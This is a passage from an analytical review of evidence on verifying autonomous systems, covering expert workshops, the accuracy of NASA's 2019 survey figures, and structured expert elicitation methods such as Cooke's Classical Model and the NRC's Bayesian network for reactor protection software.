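Workshop organisers also influence the results through their choice of participants and topics. *RIACS Workshop on the Verification and Validation of Autonomous and Adaptive Systems* (Pecheur, Visser and Simmons, 2001) describes an early meeting for NASA. The agency planned more missions than people on the ground could watch closely, but its mission managers worried about the reliability of autonomous systems. The organisers invited NASA's autonomy engineers to learn about methods they could use, and verification researchers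 to learn how complex NASA's systems were.

Such a meeting can be very useful, but this one was held to inform participants rather than to survey their opinions. Visser later co-wrote the 2006 survey of NASA researchers. Any respondents who had attended the workshop may have repeated what they heard there.

In April 2024, specialists from universities, industry and public bodies met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, summarises the discussions. The organisers had chosen five themes beforehand: formal methods, regulation and standards, the difference between AI and conventional safety, the relation between safety and security, and the acceptance of risk. Security came up at Dagstuhl because it was on the programme, and it may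 be absent from the Knauss interviews only because nobody asked about it.

The participants agreed that formal methods were unlikely to work for modelling neural networks, because the networks have too many dimensions. They thought formal methods were more promising for the software around a network, such as a monitor that blocks unsafe actions, and they knew of successful experiments in applying them to decision-making and path planning.

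The participants also objected to giving a machine learning component a safety score, because safety is a property of the whole system. A pedestrian detector that misses one person in a thousand may be acceptable in a slow vehicle with a second sensor but deadly in a fast vehicle without one. Engineers can measure the detector's performance, but they still need a way to work out what it means for the vehicle's safety, which the participants considered an unsolved problem.

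The seminar followed the Chatham House Rule, so the summary does not attribute statements to individuals. This probably helped company engineers speak openly, but readers cannot tell whether a concern came from a car maker, a regulator or a professor.

The "grand challenges" of Leahy and colleagues come from a standing working group of the IEEE, an international engineering society. Its members trace the difficulty of verification to uncertainty and context. Uncertainty is a problem because engineers usually verify a system against a model of its surroundings, and they cannot model what they do not know about. Context covers the legal, ethical and social duties that depend on the situation. For instance, a healthcare robot may correctly recognise that a patient needs help but still have to work out how to explain this and whom else to involve.

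The group's recommendations identify fairly specific gaps. A monitor can detect that a car no longer brakes as hard as it should, but something else has to decide whether the car should brake earlier, stop or avoid dangerous conditions, and engineers would have to verify that decision too. The group also wants methods for carrying a result from one level to another, for example from the signals in a camera to the rule that a car must stop for pedestrians. It orders its recommendations by how soon solutions are likely but gives no dates, which makes the forecast hard to disprove.

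*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026) reports on a five-day workshop held in June 2024 at the Lorentz Center in the Netherlands. The 30 participants came mainly from two research communities, one working on formal methods and the other on robots and software agents. Industry practitioners were also meant to attend, but only one of the 27 listed participants (the list excludes the four organisers) gives a company as employer.

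The participants discussed 11 case studies, including a drone that inspects mines, a system that helps hospital staff assess emergency patients and a robot for nuclear plants. They concluded that engineers struggle to model open environments, verify learned components, connect models with real hardware and combine different kinds of evidence into a convincing safety argument. Three groups also filled in a blank roadmap with what the future should look like, how to get there and what the milestones were. The organisers then condensed the three roadmaps into one. Participants overwhelmingly stressed the need for research across disciplines. This was to be expected, since the organisers wanted to unite two communities and hoped for joint grant proposals.

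Machine learning was not central to eight of the 11 case studies, but a group of car engineers gave it high priority. In *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), four practitioners at a car maker proposed 12 open questions about testing. Five practitioners, only one of whom had helped write the questions, rated them from 1 to 5. The two top questions, which each averaged 4.4, concerned end-to-end systems, in which a learned model does the whole job from sensor data to driving, without separate modules passing results to each other. One was how this design changes verification and validation, and the other was how to argue that the checks are complete. The older problem of an infinite number of test scenarios scored 3.2.

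Unlike most workshop reports, this one includes ratings, so readers can see how close the ranking was. With five raters, the top average of 4.4 equals 22 points. The question of whether simulations are realistic came third with an average of 4.2, or 21 points, and would have tied for first if one person had rated it a point higher. The gap between 4.4 and 3.2 is six points, which is harder to explain by one person's mood, but the ratings still describe only one company.

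### Why agreement may not be confirmation

In most of these studies, experts mention the same difficulties: unpredictable surroundings, unrealistic simulations, software that nobody can inspect, and standards that are missing or unsuitable. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent, because the researchers have read each other's work and collaborated a great deal.

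Song and colleagues at Lund cite the study by Knauss and colleagues for several of the difficulties they list. Knauss and colleagues compared their own challenges with ten papers and took the overlap as confirmation, but at least four of those papers are also in the Lund reference list. Song and colleagues cite Koopman and Wagner's 2016 article in three of their four groups of difficulties, and Koopman was later one of the four organisers at Dagstuhl. Three of the nine people who wrote the IEEE group's grand challenges, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Brian Logan, also took part in the Lorentz Center workshop. Borg and colleagues presented findings from their literature review at their own workshops.

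Agreement between studies is stronger evidence when the studies are independent. If experts' mistaken belief about a difficulty has, say, a 30 percent chance of getting into any one study, the chance that three independent studies all report it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent. Agreement between them would therefore be strong evidence that a reported difficulty is real. If the second and third studies take the belief from the first, the chance is still 30 percent, and the two extra studies add no evidence. The real studies lie somewhere in between. Interviewees have their own experience, but they also read papers and go to conferences, and researchers choose questions and group answers with earlier lists in mind.

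People who have read the same literature can also keep repeating a complaint after the facts have changed. In 2021 the Lund researchers wrote that standards for testing autonomous systems were missing. By 2026, Farrell and colleagues could cite an IEEE standard on fail-safe design and others in preparation, but objected that existing standards do not suit systems that learn and adapt. An analyst would probably code both complaints as "standards", but they require different remedies.

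Agreement is more convincing when the experts are unlikely to have taken the idea from the literature. The five raters at the car maker gave top marks to the question of how to show that testing of an end-to-end system is complete. Song and colleagues searched for research on the two top questions, found 1,389 papers and judged 17 relevant. Sixteen of these were about generating dangerous scenarios, and only one addressed completeness. The raters could still have picked up the question from colleagues, but they were clearly not repeating a common idea from the research literature. Neither was the expert who wanted to convert scenarios into mileage.

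Interviewees in several studies distrusted simulations, and one of the case studies at the Lorentz Center provides evidence on this concern that is independent of the interviews. Engineers had written 20 requirements for a robotic arm that grasps space debris, for example that it must touch the object in the right place and avoid collisions. They tested the system in simulation and on real hardware, and introduced faults to see whether monitors would detect them. The monitors did, but some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the physical equipment. The experiment shows that the problem the interviewees described can occur, but it involved only one system, so it does not show how often simulations mislead engineers.

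## How accurate the survey percentages are

Interviews and workshops can show that engineers face a difficulty, but only the questionnaires can estimate how many of them face it. NASA's 2019 survey is a good one to check because its published results include the number of people who answered each question. Of those who answered one question especially relevant to safety, 56 percent said their project had specifically verified and validated its autonomous functions. That figure could be wrong because of chance, because the people who did not answer differed from those who did, or because those who did answer misremembered or wanted to look good.

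### How 129 people became 32

| Point in the questionnaire | People | Share of the 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 129 | – |
| Had worked on autonomous systems or used model-based methods | 110 | 100% |
| Rated the severity of a failure | 97 | 88% |
| Said where their autonomous code came from | 69 | 63% |
| Gave their role in the project | 34 | 31% |
| Described at least one autonomous component | 38 | 35% |
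| Answered the question on certification | 41 | 37% |
| Said whether they had specifically checked autonomous functions | 32 | 29% |

Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues point out that some people did not complete the later sections, but most of the loss came earlier. The number of answers fell by only nine between the question on certification and the one on autonomous functions. Some people had good reason to skip earlier questions, since anyone who had never worked on autonomy had no autonomous code or components to describe. But the question about roles applied to everyone. Only 34 people answered it, while 41 answered the later question on certification, so at least seven people skipped the role question and carried on. They may have worried that their role and industry together would identify them.

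The table starts with the 129 because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. The researchers sent it through mailing lists and online forums, whose readers they could not count.

### What chance could do

Of the 32 people who answered the question about autonomous functions, 18 said yes, seven said no and seven chose "not applicable". If the 32 were a random sample from a large population of engineers, a different draw would have produced a somewhat different share. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a share p among n people, its two ends are

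(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With p = 18/32 = 0.5625 and n = 32, this becomes (0.6225 ± 0.1821)/1.12, or about 39 to 72 percent. If researchers drew many random samples of this size and calculated an interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true share.

The simpler formula taught in most introductory courses, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same result here but works poorly when few people say yes. For example, only four of 36 respondents had checked security. The simple formula gives a range of 1 to 21 percent for that share, while the Wilson interval is 4 to 25 percent.

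The result also depends on whether the seven people who chose "not applicable" are counted. Most of them presumably had no autonomous functions to check. Without them, 18 of 25 people (72 percent) said yes, with an interval of 52 to 86 percent. This higher figure is probably the better estimate of how often teams check their autonomous functions.

All these intervals assume random sampling, but the 2019 respondents were a convenience sample. The intervals therefore show how much the percentages could vary by chance in a random sample as small as 32 answers. They do not cover errors that come from who was invited and who answered.

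### What the missing answers could do

Of the 110 eligible people, 78 did not answer the question about autonomous functions, and 18 of the other 32 said yes. If none of the 78 would have said yes, the share among all 110 would be 16 percent (18/110). If all 78 would have, it would be 87 percent (96/110). Without any assumption about the people who did not answer, the share could be anywhere from 16 to 87 percent.

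This way of calculating bounds comes from economics. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply it to election polls. They show that the distance between the bounds always equals the share of people who did not answer, here 71 percentage points, whatever the respondents said. More respondents do not help unless a larger proportion of people respond. Dominitz and Manski also combine missing answers and chance in one figure, the total margin of error:

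½√(R²/N + (1 − R)²),

where R is the response rate and N the number of respondents. The R²/N part comes from chance and shrinks as N grows. The (1 − R)² part comes from non-response and stays the same. For R = 32/110 and N = 32, the total is 35.5 points. With 320 respondents and the same response rate, it would still be 35.5 points.

Such bounds are very cautious. In a summer 2024 presidential poll, the *New York Times* and Siena College reached 1,532 voters after calling more than 113,000, a response rate of about 1.4 percent. They published a margin of error of 2.8 points, but Dominitz and Manski's formula gives 49. Election polls rarely miss by anywhere near that much, because people who ignore pollsters often vote much like those who answer. Pollsters can also weight their samples to match the population by age, sex or region, and can later check their estimates against the election result.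 Researchers who survey autonomy experts have no count of the population to weight by and no comparable result to check against.

An assumption about the missing people can narrow the range. If between 30 and 70 percent of the 78 would have said yes, the share among the 110 lies between 38 and 66 percent. Dominitz and Manski recommend making such assumptions explicit, so that others can see how much of the precision comes from the data.

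The 110 also include some people who had used model-based methods only on conventional software. Counting only the 38 people who described autonomous components excludes them. If the 25 people who answered yes or no were all among the 38, then 13 answers are missing and the share is between 18/38 and 31/38, or 47 and 82 percent. That range is more informative, but it leaves out anyone who had worked on autonomy and quit the survey before the component questions.

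Engineers whose teams had checked their autonomous functions may have been more likely to continue with the survey because they had something to report. If so, the share of yes answers among respondents is too high. The published results contain no evidence on whether this happened.

### Fifty-eight components from 38 people

Much of the survey's data on autonomy is about components, and one respondent could describe several. Two planners built by the same team often share tools, habits and a manager, and the same person rates both. A second component from the same respondent therefore usually adds less information than one from a new respondent.

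Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, the factor by which the grouping of answers increases the variance of an estimate. If every respondent describes m components, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here ρ (rho) measures how similar the components that one person describes are. It is 0 when they are no more alike than components from different people and 1 when they are identical. Dividing the number of components by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. When some people describe more components than others, m is calculated by squaring each person's number of components, adding the squares, and dividing by the total number of components.

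Calculating m requires knowing how many components each person described, and the paper's account cannot be right. It has 28 people describing one component, six describing two, and two people each describing three, four and eight. That makes 40 people and 70 components, instead of 38 and 58. If 28 people did describe one component, and at least one person described each of the other numbers, only one combination fits both totals: six people with two components, two with three, one with four and one with eight. So probably only one respondent described eight components, although the paper implies two.

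With these numbers, m is 150/58, or about 2.6. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is about 1.8, and the 58 components give about as much precision as 32 independent ones. If ρ is 1, they give about as much as 22 independent ones, which is fewer than the number of respondents because the person with eight components has eight times the influence of a person with one.

In the survey, teams had developed 38 percent of the components (22 of 58) with model-based methods. Treating the components as independent gives an interval of 27 to 51 percent. The interval widens to 23 to 55 percent if ρ is 0.5, and to 21 to 58 percent if ρ is 1. A high ρ is plausible for this question because a team that buys a modelling tool tends to use it for everything. For the type of algorithm, ρ may be much lower, because a spacecraft needs a planner and a diagnosis program but rarely two of either.

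A simpler check is to leave out the engineer with eight components. The model-based share of the other 50 components is 28 percent if all eight were model-based and 44 percent if none were. The paper does not report how many of the eight were model-based, so a reader cannot tell how much one engineer's answers changed the result.

### Other figures that do not fit

The paper contains more mistakes that can be found with simple arithmetic. A percentage of a small group can take only certain values because it must represent a whole number of people. In a group of 34, for instance, six people are 18 percent and seven are 21 percent, so no result can be 19 or 20 percent.

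| What the paper reports | Problem | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 percent checked security, but the recommendations give 4 percent | The two figures disagree | Four people out of 36 are 11 percent, and someone wrote the number of people as a percentage |
| 6 percent did not check their models, but the summary has only 6 percent checking them | The two statements are opposites | The summary lacks the word "not" |
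| Developers specified requirements in the same way as for the rest of the system for 53 percent of components | 31 of 58 is 53 percent, but the question covered 51 components | The share should be 61 percent |
| 19 percent of 33 people checked reused software | No whole number out of 33 gives 19 percent | Six out of 32 people |
| 20 percent of 34 people used simulation-based testing and 19 percent used unit and integration testing | No whole number out of 34 gives either figure | These are shares of all the answers ticked |

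The last mistake affects the results most. If the 34 people ticked three methods each on average, 20 percent of the ticks would mean that about 60 percent of them used simulation-based testing. The 3 percent for automated analysis would become about 9 percent. Automated analysis would still be rare, but a reader who took the published figures literally would conclude that four in five teams did not use simulation.

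None of these corrections reverses a main finding. Readers can spot the mistakes only because the researchers printed the number of respondents beside most of their figures. A report that left out these numbers could contain as many mistakes without anyone noticing.

### Do the researchers' precautions work?

Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues made their survey anonymous and let respondents skip questions, because people might exaggerate their skills or fear the consequences of an honest answer. They aimed to prevent misunderstandings by running a pilot and providing written definitions, and to make the respondents representative by recruiting widely. They also believe that, with more than 100 respondents, errors of memory cancelled out.

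People try to look good in surveys. In *Social Desirability Bias in Voter Turnout Reports*, Holbrook and Krosnick note that surveys usually find higher turnout than the official count. They tried keeping each person's answer secret by reading respondents a list of statements and asking only how many were true of them. Only one of two groups had a list that included having voted, so the difference between the groups' averages gave the share who said they voted. In a national telephone survey, this method produced a significantly lower turnout estimate than the direct question. Engineers may find it just as awkward to admit that nobody tested the planner. The pressure was probably weaker in NASA's survey, where respondents typed their answers without an interviewer listening.

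But anonymity can also make answers less accurate, as Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues (2012) concluded in *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports*. They accept that people admit to more disreputable behaviour when nobody can identify them, but argue that more admissions do not prove greater accuracy. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, they were cautious about how far the result applies and worried particularly about students who fill in questionnaires for course credit and may take anonymity as permission to be careless. Carelessness is less of a concern with NASA's respondents, who were volunteers with an interest in the subject. The bigger problem is that nobody can compare an anonymous answer with the project's files.

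Letting people skip questions has a similar drawback. An engineer who doesn't want to admit to a missing safety check can leave the question blank instead of lying, so the missing answers come disproportionately from teams that lack the check.

The pilot probably made the questions clearer, but its participants were colleagues and contacts of the researchers and may have understood the terms as the researchers did. Other respondents could interpret "specifically verify and validate autonomous functionality" differently. For example, a team that flew its whole drone many times has also tested the planner, but engineers would disagree on whether that counts as specific verification. If three of the 18 people who answered yes had only such general tests in mind, a stricter wording would have lowered the share from 56 to 47 percent.

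Caldas and colleagues asked robot developers whether each guideline was useful for robots in general and whether it was applicable to systems they had worked on. Guidelines on specifying a robot's behaviour rated well for usefulness but less well for applicability. Some respondents explained that such work was a job for senior developers, not quality assurance teams. Asking only about usefulness would have made the guidelines look readier for practice than they were. The answer scale also had no neutral option, so undecided respondents had to agree, disagree or leave the question blank.

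### Why a shared error does not cancel

When some engineers overestimate and others underestimate, the errors partly cancel in the average. If individual estimates are typically off by 20 percentage points in either direction, the average of 32 estimates is typically off by 20/√32, or about 3.5 points, and the average of 3,200 by about a third of a point. But if the engineers also share a tendency to overestimate by 10 points, this raises the average by 10 points whether 32 or 3,200 of them respond.

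Software developers do seem to share some errors. Beller, Gousios and colleagues (2019), in *Developer Testing in the IDE*, used add-ons for code-writing programs to record how 2,443 developers worked over two and a half years. When developers installed one of the add-ons, they could estimate how they would divide their time. On average they expected to spend about half of it on testing, but the recordings showed 28 percent. Students spent 9 percent of their time on testing and overestimated it by a factor of three. Many developers also claimed to practise test-driven development, which means writing each test before the code it checks. They followed the method at all in only 12 percent of the projects for which they made this claim, and then only to a small degree.

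The add-ons could not record manual testing or tests that ran on a separate server, so developers may have spent more than 28 percent of their time testing. Their estimates were also closer to forecasts than to memories. Still, a nearly twofold gap is hard to explain by unrecorded work alone, and the finding about test-driven development does not depend on estimating hours. Beller and colleagues doubt that researchers can trust developers' answers without a further check, especially when the researchers do not know the respondents, and NASA's respondents were anonymous.

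Nobody has measured whether autonomy engineers overstate their checking in the same way. If they do, the true share of teams that specifically checked their autonomous functions is lower than the survey figure, and a larger survey would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error. Having respondents consult records may improve accuracy more than surveying more people. Beller and colleagues cite research in which people's time estimates became quite accurate once they had written records of their earlier estimates. A questionnaire could similarly ask respondents to open the project's test plan before answering.

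Wide recruitment does not remove shared errors either. By May 2021, two American surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, with about 250,000 and 75,000 responses a week, overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 and 14 percentage points respectively. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) showed this by comparing them with official vaccination figures. The huge samples made the wrong estimates look extremely precise. *Survey Research in Software Engineering* (2017) calls too small a sample the major threat to any survey in the field, but the vaccination surveys suggest otherwise.

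*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply by the designers of one of these surveys, argues that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose. A survey with a constant bias can still track a trend, because subtracting one week's result from another's removes the bias. The planned repeat of NASA's questionnaire could also track a trend if the same kinds of people answer and overstate by the same amount, but that would be hard to establish with anonymous volunteers recruited through forums.

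Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues make the strongest claim, that having respondents from different industries and regions ensures a representative population. A varied sample is better than one from a single company, but 40 percent of the respondents who named an industry worked in the space industry, and nobody knows the true proportion of autonomy engineers who do. *Worse Than Spam* (2017) reports that surveys of professional developers in general often have the same problem. A review, *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020), found that researchers mostly used convenience samples or picked participants for a purpose, and concluded that the field has a "generalizability crisis". Such samples can sometimes be representative, as the review points out, but it is hard to know when they are.

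### A response rate of about 5 percent

Caldas and colleagues can come closer to calculating a response rate than the NASA team can, because they counted the emails they sent. After removing duplicates, they had sent 1,032 emails and received 55 answers, or 5.3 percent.

The response rate to the emails is uncertain because the researchers also advertised the survey on the forum for users of the Robot Operating System. About 1,600 users opened the post, which led to 60 clicks on the developer questionnaire and eight on the one for quality assurance teams. In total, 33 developers and 22 quality assurance staff answered. If each click was a different person, all 33 developers and eight of the quality assurance staff could have come from the forum. The emails would then have produced only 14 answers, a rate of 1.4 percent. If nobody came from the forum, the rate is 5.3 percent.

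A low response rate biases the results only if people's reasons for responding are related to their answers. They may well have been related in this survey, since people who care about testing robots in the field are more likely to open an email about it and to approve of advice on it. With a response rate of 5.3 percent, bounds that assume nothing about the people who did not respond are nearly useless. Even if all 55 respondents had called a guideline useful, the share among everyone who received an email could be anywhere from about 5 to 100 percent.

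Caldas and colleagues also tested whether agreement with each guideline was statistically significant, and it was, except for the applicability of three guidelines. Like the Wilson interval, such a test accounts for chance in a random sample. It cannot show whether the roughly 95 percent who did not answer would have agreed. To follow up on the doubtful guidelines, the researchers wrote to 15 respondents who had disagreed and left an address, and ten replied. They explained, for example, that academic projects often hold little sensitive data, so their teams see no need for a guideline on security and privacy. The researchers then revised the text.

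### What to publish with a percentage

Many reports do not contain enough information for checks like these. According to *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025), reviews of the field have found that survey papers frequently omit details of recruitment and non-response. For a percentage to be usable, its readers need:

- the number of people invited through each channel and the number who answered, or a plain statement that nobody knows
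- the exact wording of the question, the answer options and the rule for who saw it
- the count behind the percentage, and whether it counts people, components or ticks
- the treatment of "not applicable" and blank answers
- the number of components from each respondent, if components are the unit
- the steps taken to detect duplicate answers and answers written by AI

The paper on NASA's 2019 survey meets several of these requirements. It includes a flowchart of the questionnaire, describes how the researchers recruited people and gives the number of respondents with most results. The repeat survey will need a way to detect AI-written answers, which were hardly a concern in 2019, because anyone can now have a chatbot fill in an anonymous online form.

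The researchers could also use their existing data to publish a comparison of how severe a failure was rated by people who answered the question about autonomous functions and by those who did not. Similar ratings would mean that the two groups were alike at least in how dangerous their systems were. But if the people with the most dangerous systems stopped answering, the 56 percent figure would be a poor guide to the projects where checking matters most.

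## Asking experts for failure probabilities

An accurate survey percentage is still not an estimate of risk. Respondents to NASA's 2019 questionnaire called system complexity a moderate or major difficulty for 67 percent of components. Even if that figure held for every autonomy engineer in the world, a regulator could not tell from it whether one of those components will fail once in a hundred flights or once in a million.

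A risk estimate needs an event, an amount of exposure and a probability, for example that a planner fails to return a plan in time for one request in 10,000. A difficulty rating includes none of these. The hardest component may be the most reliable if the team spent the most time on it, and two engineers who both tick "major difficulty" may have in mind failure rates that differ by a factor of 1,000. Severity classes don't give a probability either.

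In structured elicitation, experts estimate an unknown failure probability and say how uncertain they are about it. Cooke's classical model is the best-known procedure that also tests the experts.

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke published his Classical Model, a method of structured expert elicitation, in 1991. Researchers have since applied structured elicitation to volcanic hazards, food-borne disease and the contribution of melting ice sheets to sea-level rise, according to Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. In Cooke's method, experts answer target questions, which are the ones the organisers want answered, and seed questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know but the experts do not. For autonomy software, a seed question might be how many faults testers found in an earlier rover's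 planner during the last month of testing.

For each question, an expert gives three values, usually the 5, 50 and 95 percent quantiles. An expert who answers 4, 12 and 30 faults thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the true number is below 4, a 50 percent chance that it is below 12, and a 95 percent chance that it is below 30. The three values divide the possible answers into four ranges with probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent. Over many seed questions, the true answers should fall into the ranges in about those proportions.

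Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions, with these results:

| Where the true answer fell | Expected out of 10 | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 4.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |

Both experts are overconfident. An expert's 5% to 95% range should miss the true answer on about one question in ten, but A's missed four times and B's missed seven times.

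The calibration score measures how badly the results fit the stated probabilities. With N seed questions, the first step is to calculate

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ),

where sₖ is the share of true answers that fell into range k, pₖ is the probability the expert gave that range, and the sum covers all four ranges. An empty range adds nothing. T is 0 if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they move apart. For the two experts it is

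A: 20 × (0.2 ln 4 + 0.3 ln 0.667 + 0.3 ln 0.667 + 0.2 ln 4) = 6.22

B: 20 × (0.4 ln 8 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.1 ln 0.222 + 0.3 ln 6) = 21.13

The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. The method calculates it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of ranges. Expert A scores about 0.10 and Expert B about 0.0001. The best possible result with ten questions is counts of one, four, four and one across the four ranges, which scores about 0.83.

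The chi-squared distribution is only a rough approximation with so few questions, and it makes A look better calibrated than an exact calculation would. A well-calibrated expert would miss four or more of ten such ranges only about 1.3 percent of the time.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the method also has an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the organisers take the smallest interval containing all the experts' values and the true answer, and extend it by 10 percent at each end. If rₖ is the fraction of this interval that range k takes up, the information score for the question is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ). The expert's overall information score is the average over the seed questions. On an interval from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, while an expert who answers 10, 50 and 90 scores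 0.04.

Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, except that experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The organisers choose the cut-off that gives the combined answer the highest score when it is scored as if it came from another expert. If A and B are equally informative, A gets about 1,000 times as much weight as B. B could not make up for this by giving narrower ranges, because even the large difference between the two sets of answers above changes the information score only about thirtyfold.

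The final result is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Suppose expert A sees a 10 percent chance that a planner fails more than once in 10,000 requests, and expert B sees a 50 percent chance. Equal weights would give 30 percent. Cooke's weights give just over 10 percent because B receives almost no weight.

### Performance weights or equal weights

Ten questions are a small basis for a ratio of 1,000 to 1. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Clemen, a critic of the method, who suggested that the method probably needs more than ten seed questions to perform well. But each extra question takes more of the experts' time, and Hanea and Nane already call the method fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

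The seed questions also need to be independent, and organisers rarely check this. If they all come from one test campaign that went unusually badly, most of the true answers will be higher than anyone could have expected, and every expert will look miscalibrated. In Calleo's simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68 percent of well-calibrated experts in a test that should reject 5 percent. In three real studies from the social sciences, 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, then however many there are, they can't carry more information than about 15 independent ones.

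This is the same design effect that makes 58 components from 38 respondents count as fewer than 58 independent answers, but here it can greatly change the weights. If the ten questions for A and B were equivalent to only five independent ones, both values of T would halve. The calibration scores would rise to about 0.37 and 0.014, and the ratio of the weights would fall from about 1,000:1 to 26:1.

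Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* counts 33 applications of the method between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. If that means passing a test at the usual 5 percent level, only about one in 20 well-calibrated experts should have failed. Dependence between seed questions may explain some of the failures, but probably not most of them. An organiser who picks a single expert by reputation therefore has a good chance of getting a badly calibrated one.

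In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke found that, overall, performance weights produced more accurate and more informative combinations of expert judgments than equal weights. Performance weights scored higher in 32 of the 33 studies when both methods were tested on the same seed questions used to set the performance weights.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that comparisons of this kind may favour Cooke's method. They score the result by calibration times information, which is also the formula for the weights, and they reuse the questions that set those weights. The reuse is more serious because the method chooses its cut-off to make the combination do well on those questions. An almost perfect record in these comparisons is therefore weak evidence for the method.

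A fair comparison would use the target questions, but their answers seldom become known, so researchers set the weights with some of the seed questions and score the combination on the rest. In *Respectability looming for expert judgment*, published in the magazine Resources, Cooke reports that he and Colson demonstrated validity on held-out questions for the studies after 2006. This avoids testing the weights on the questions used to set them, but it doesn't settle the choice of yardstick. Critics also point out that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, so stating their true beliefs may not give experts their best expected score.

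Performance weights probably have an advantage on questions that resemble the seed questions. In an experiment by Cooke and Goossens, teachers at a technical training institution scored significantly better than their students on technical questions, which is some evidence that the scores reflect real expertise. But held-out questions come from the same set of seed questions, so doing well on held-out questions about monthly fault counts may mean little when the target is a failure that happens once in a million hours.

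### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Cooke's method does not require experts to talk to each other, whereas in a Delphi study they exchange views, but only through the organisers. Each expert answers alone, the organisers send everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts can revise their answers in further rounds. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes the core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior engineer to sway the others. But experts may also move towards the middle answer simply because it is in the middle, so convergence does not necessarily make the answers more accurate.

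In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts first write down their own judgements and then discuss them openly with a facilitator, who helps them agree on one distribution that an impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion. SHELF does not calculate weights for the experts, so each expert's influence depends on how far they persuade the others. The result therefore depends on the facilitator's skill at keeping the most confident speaker from prevailing through confidence alone.

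In the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts make a first estimate alone, discuss everyone's estimates, and then privately make a second one. They do not have to agree, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous language, encourage critical thinking and share evidence. For each quantity, experts typically give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and then their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Thinking about the extremes before the best guess is supposed to reduce overconfidence.

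Such a discussion could have cleared up the ambiguous wording in NASA's questionnaire, but it cannot show which experts are well calibrated. To find that out, organisers have to add seed questions, which they can do with any of these procedures.

### Software that shuts down reactors

A nuclear plant's protection system shuts the reactor down when a measurement such as pressure passes a set limit. Researchers have been eliciting probabilities for the software in these systems since the 1990s. Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues (1998) built one of the early models for assessing the software's safety and found it hard to get experts to provide the large tables of probabilities the model needed.

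The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, later sponsored a much bigger attempt. The NRC's *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model*, published in 2018, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a table giving the probability of each effect for every state of its causes. In this network, the quality of development affects how many defects programmers introduce, and the quality of verification and validation affects how many of them reviewers and testers find. The calculation runs through five phases, from requirements to installation. The defects remaining at the end determine the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the software does not act when required.

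| Round | Experts | What the researchers asked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | Whether the network had the right causes and connections |
| 2 | 7 | Probabilities and defect rates for nuclear safety software in general |
| 3 | 1 for each of two systems | How well the developers had carried out each activity: high, medium or low |

Only two of the seven experts in the second round completed the whole questionnaire. The number of questions was probably one reason. The model's quality rating is based on 125 activities, such as hazard analysis or writing a test plan, and each needs a table of nine probabilities. An expert therefore has to provide 1,125 numbers before reaching the questions about defects. Some experts gave single values where the researchers had asked for a range.

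For defects, the NRC researchers asked experts for the same 5%, 50% and 95% values as in Cooke's model. One question was how many defects medium-quality developers introduce in the requirements phase per function point, a unit of software size based on what a program does. The experts' median answers were 0.012, 0.1, 0.7, 1.0 and 4.0. For a small protection program of 50 function points, these answers range from less than one defect to 200. The experts also disagreed about how many defects from earlier phases a good team catches. On one such question, three put the chance of catching a defect at 75% to 85%, one at 30% and one at 12%.

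The researchers describe no seed questions, so the elicitation provides no way to tell whether the engineer who answered 0.012 or the one who answered 4.0 was closer to the truth. They combined all the answers into one broad distribution and adjusted it with published defect data and the fault reports of the two systems. To check how much the outliers mattered, they left out the two most different opinions on defect rates. The estimated number of defects introduced in the installation phase fell by 59 percent, but in three of the other phases it changed by less than 5 percent.

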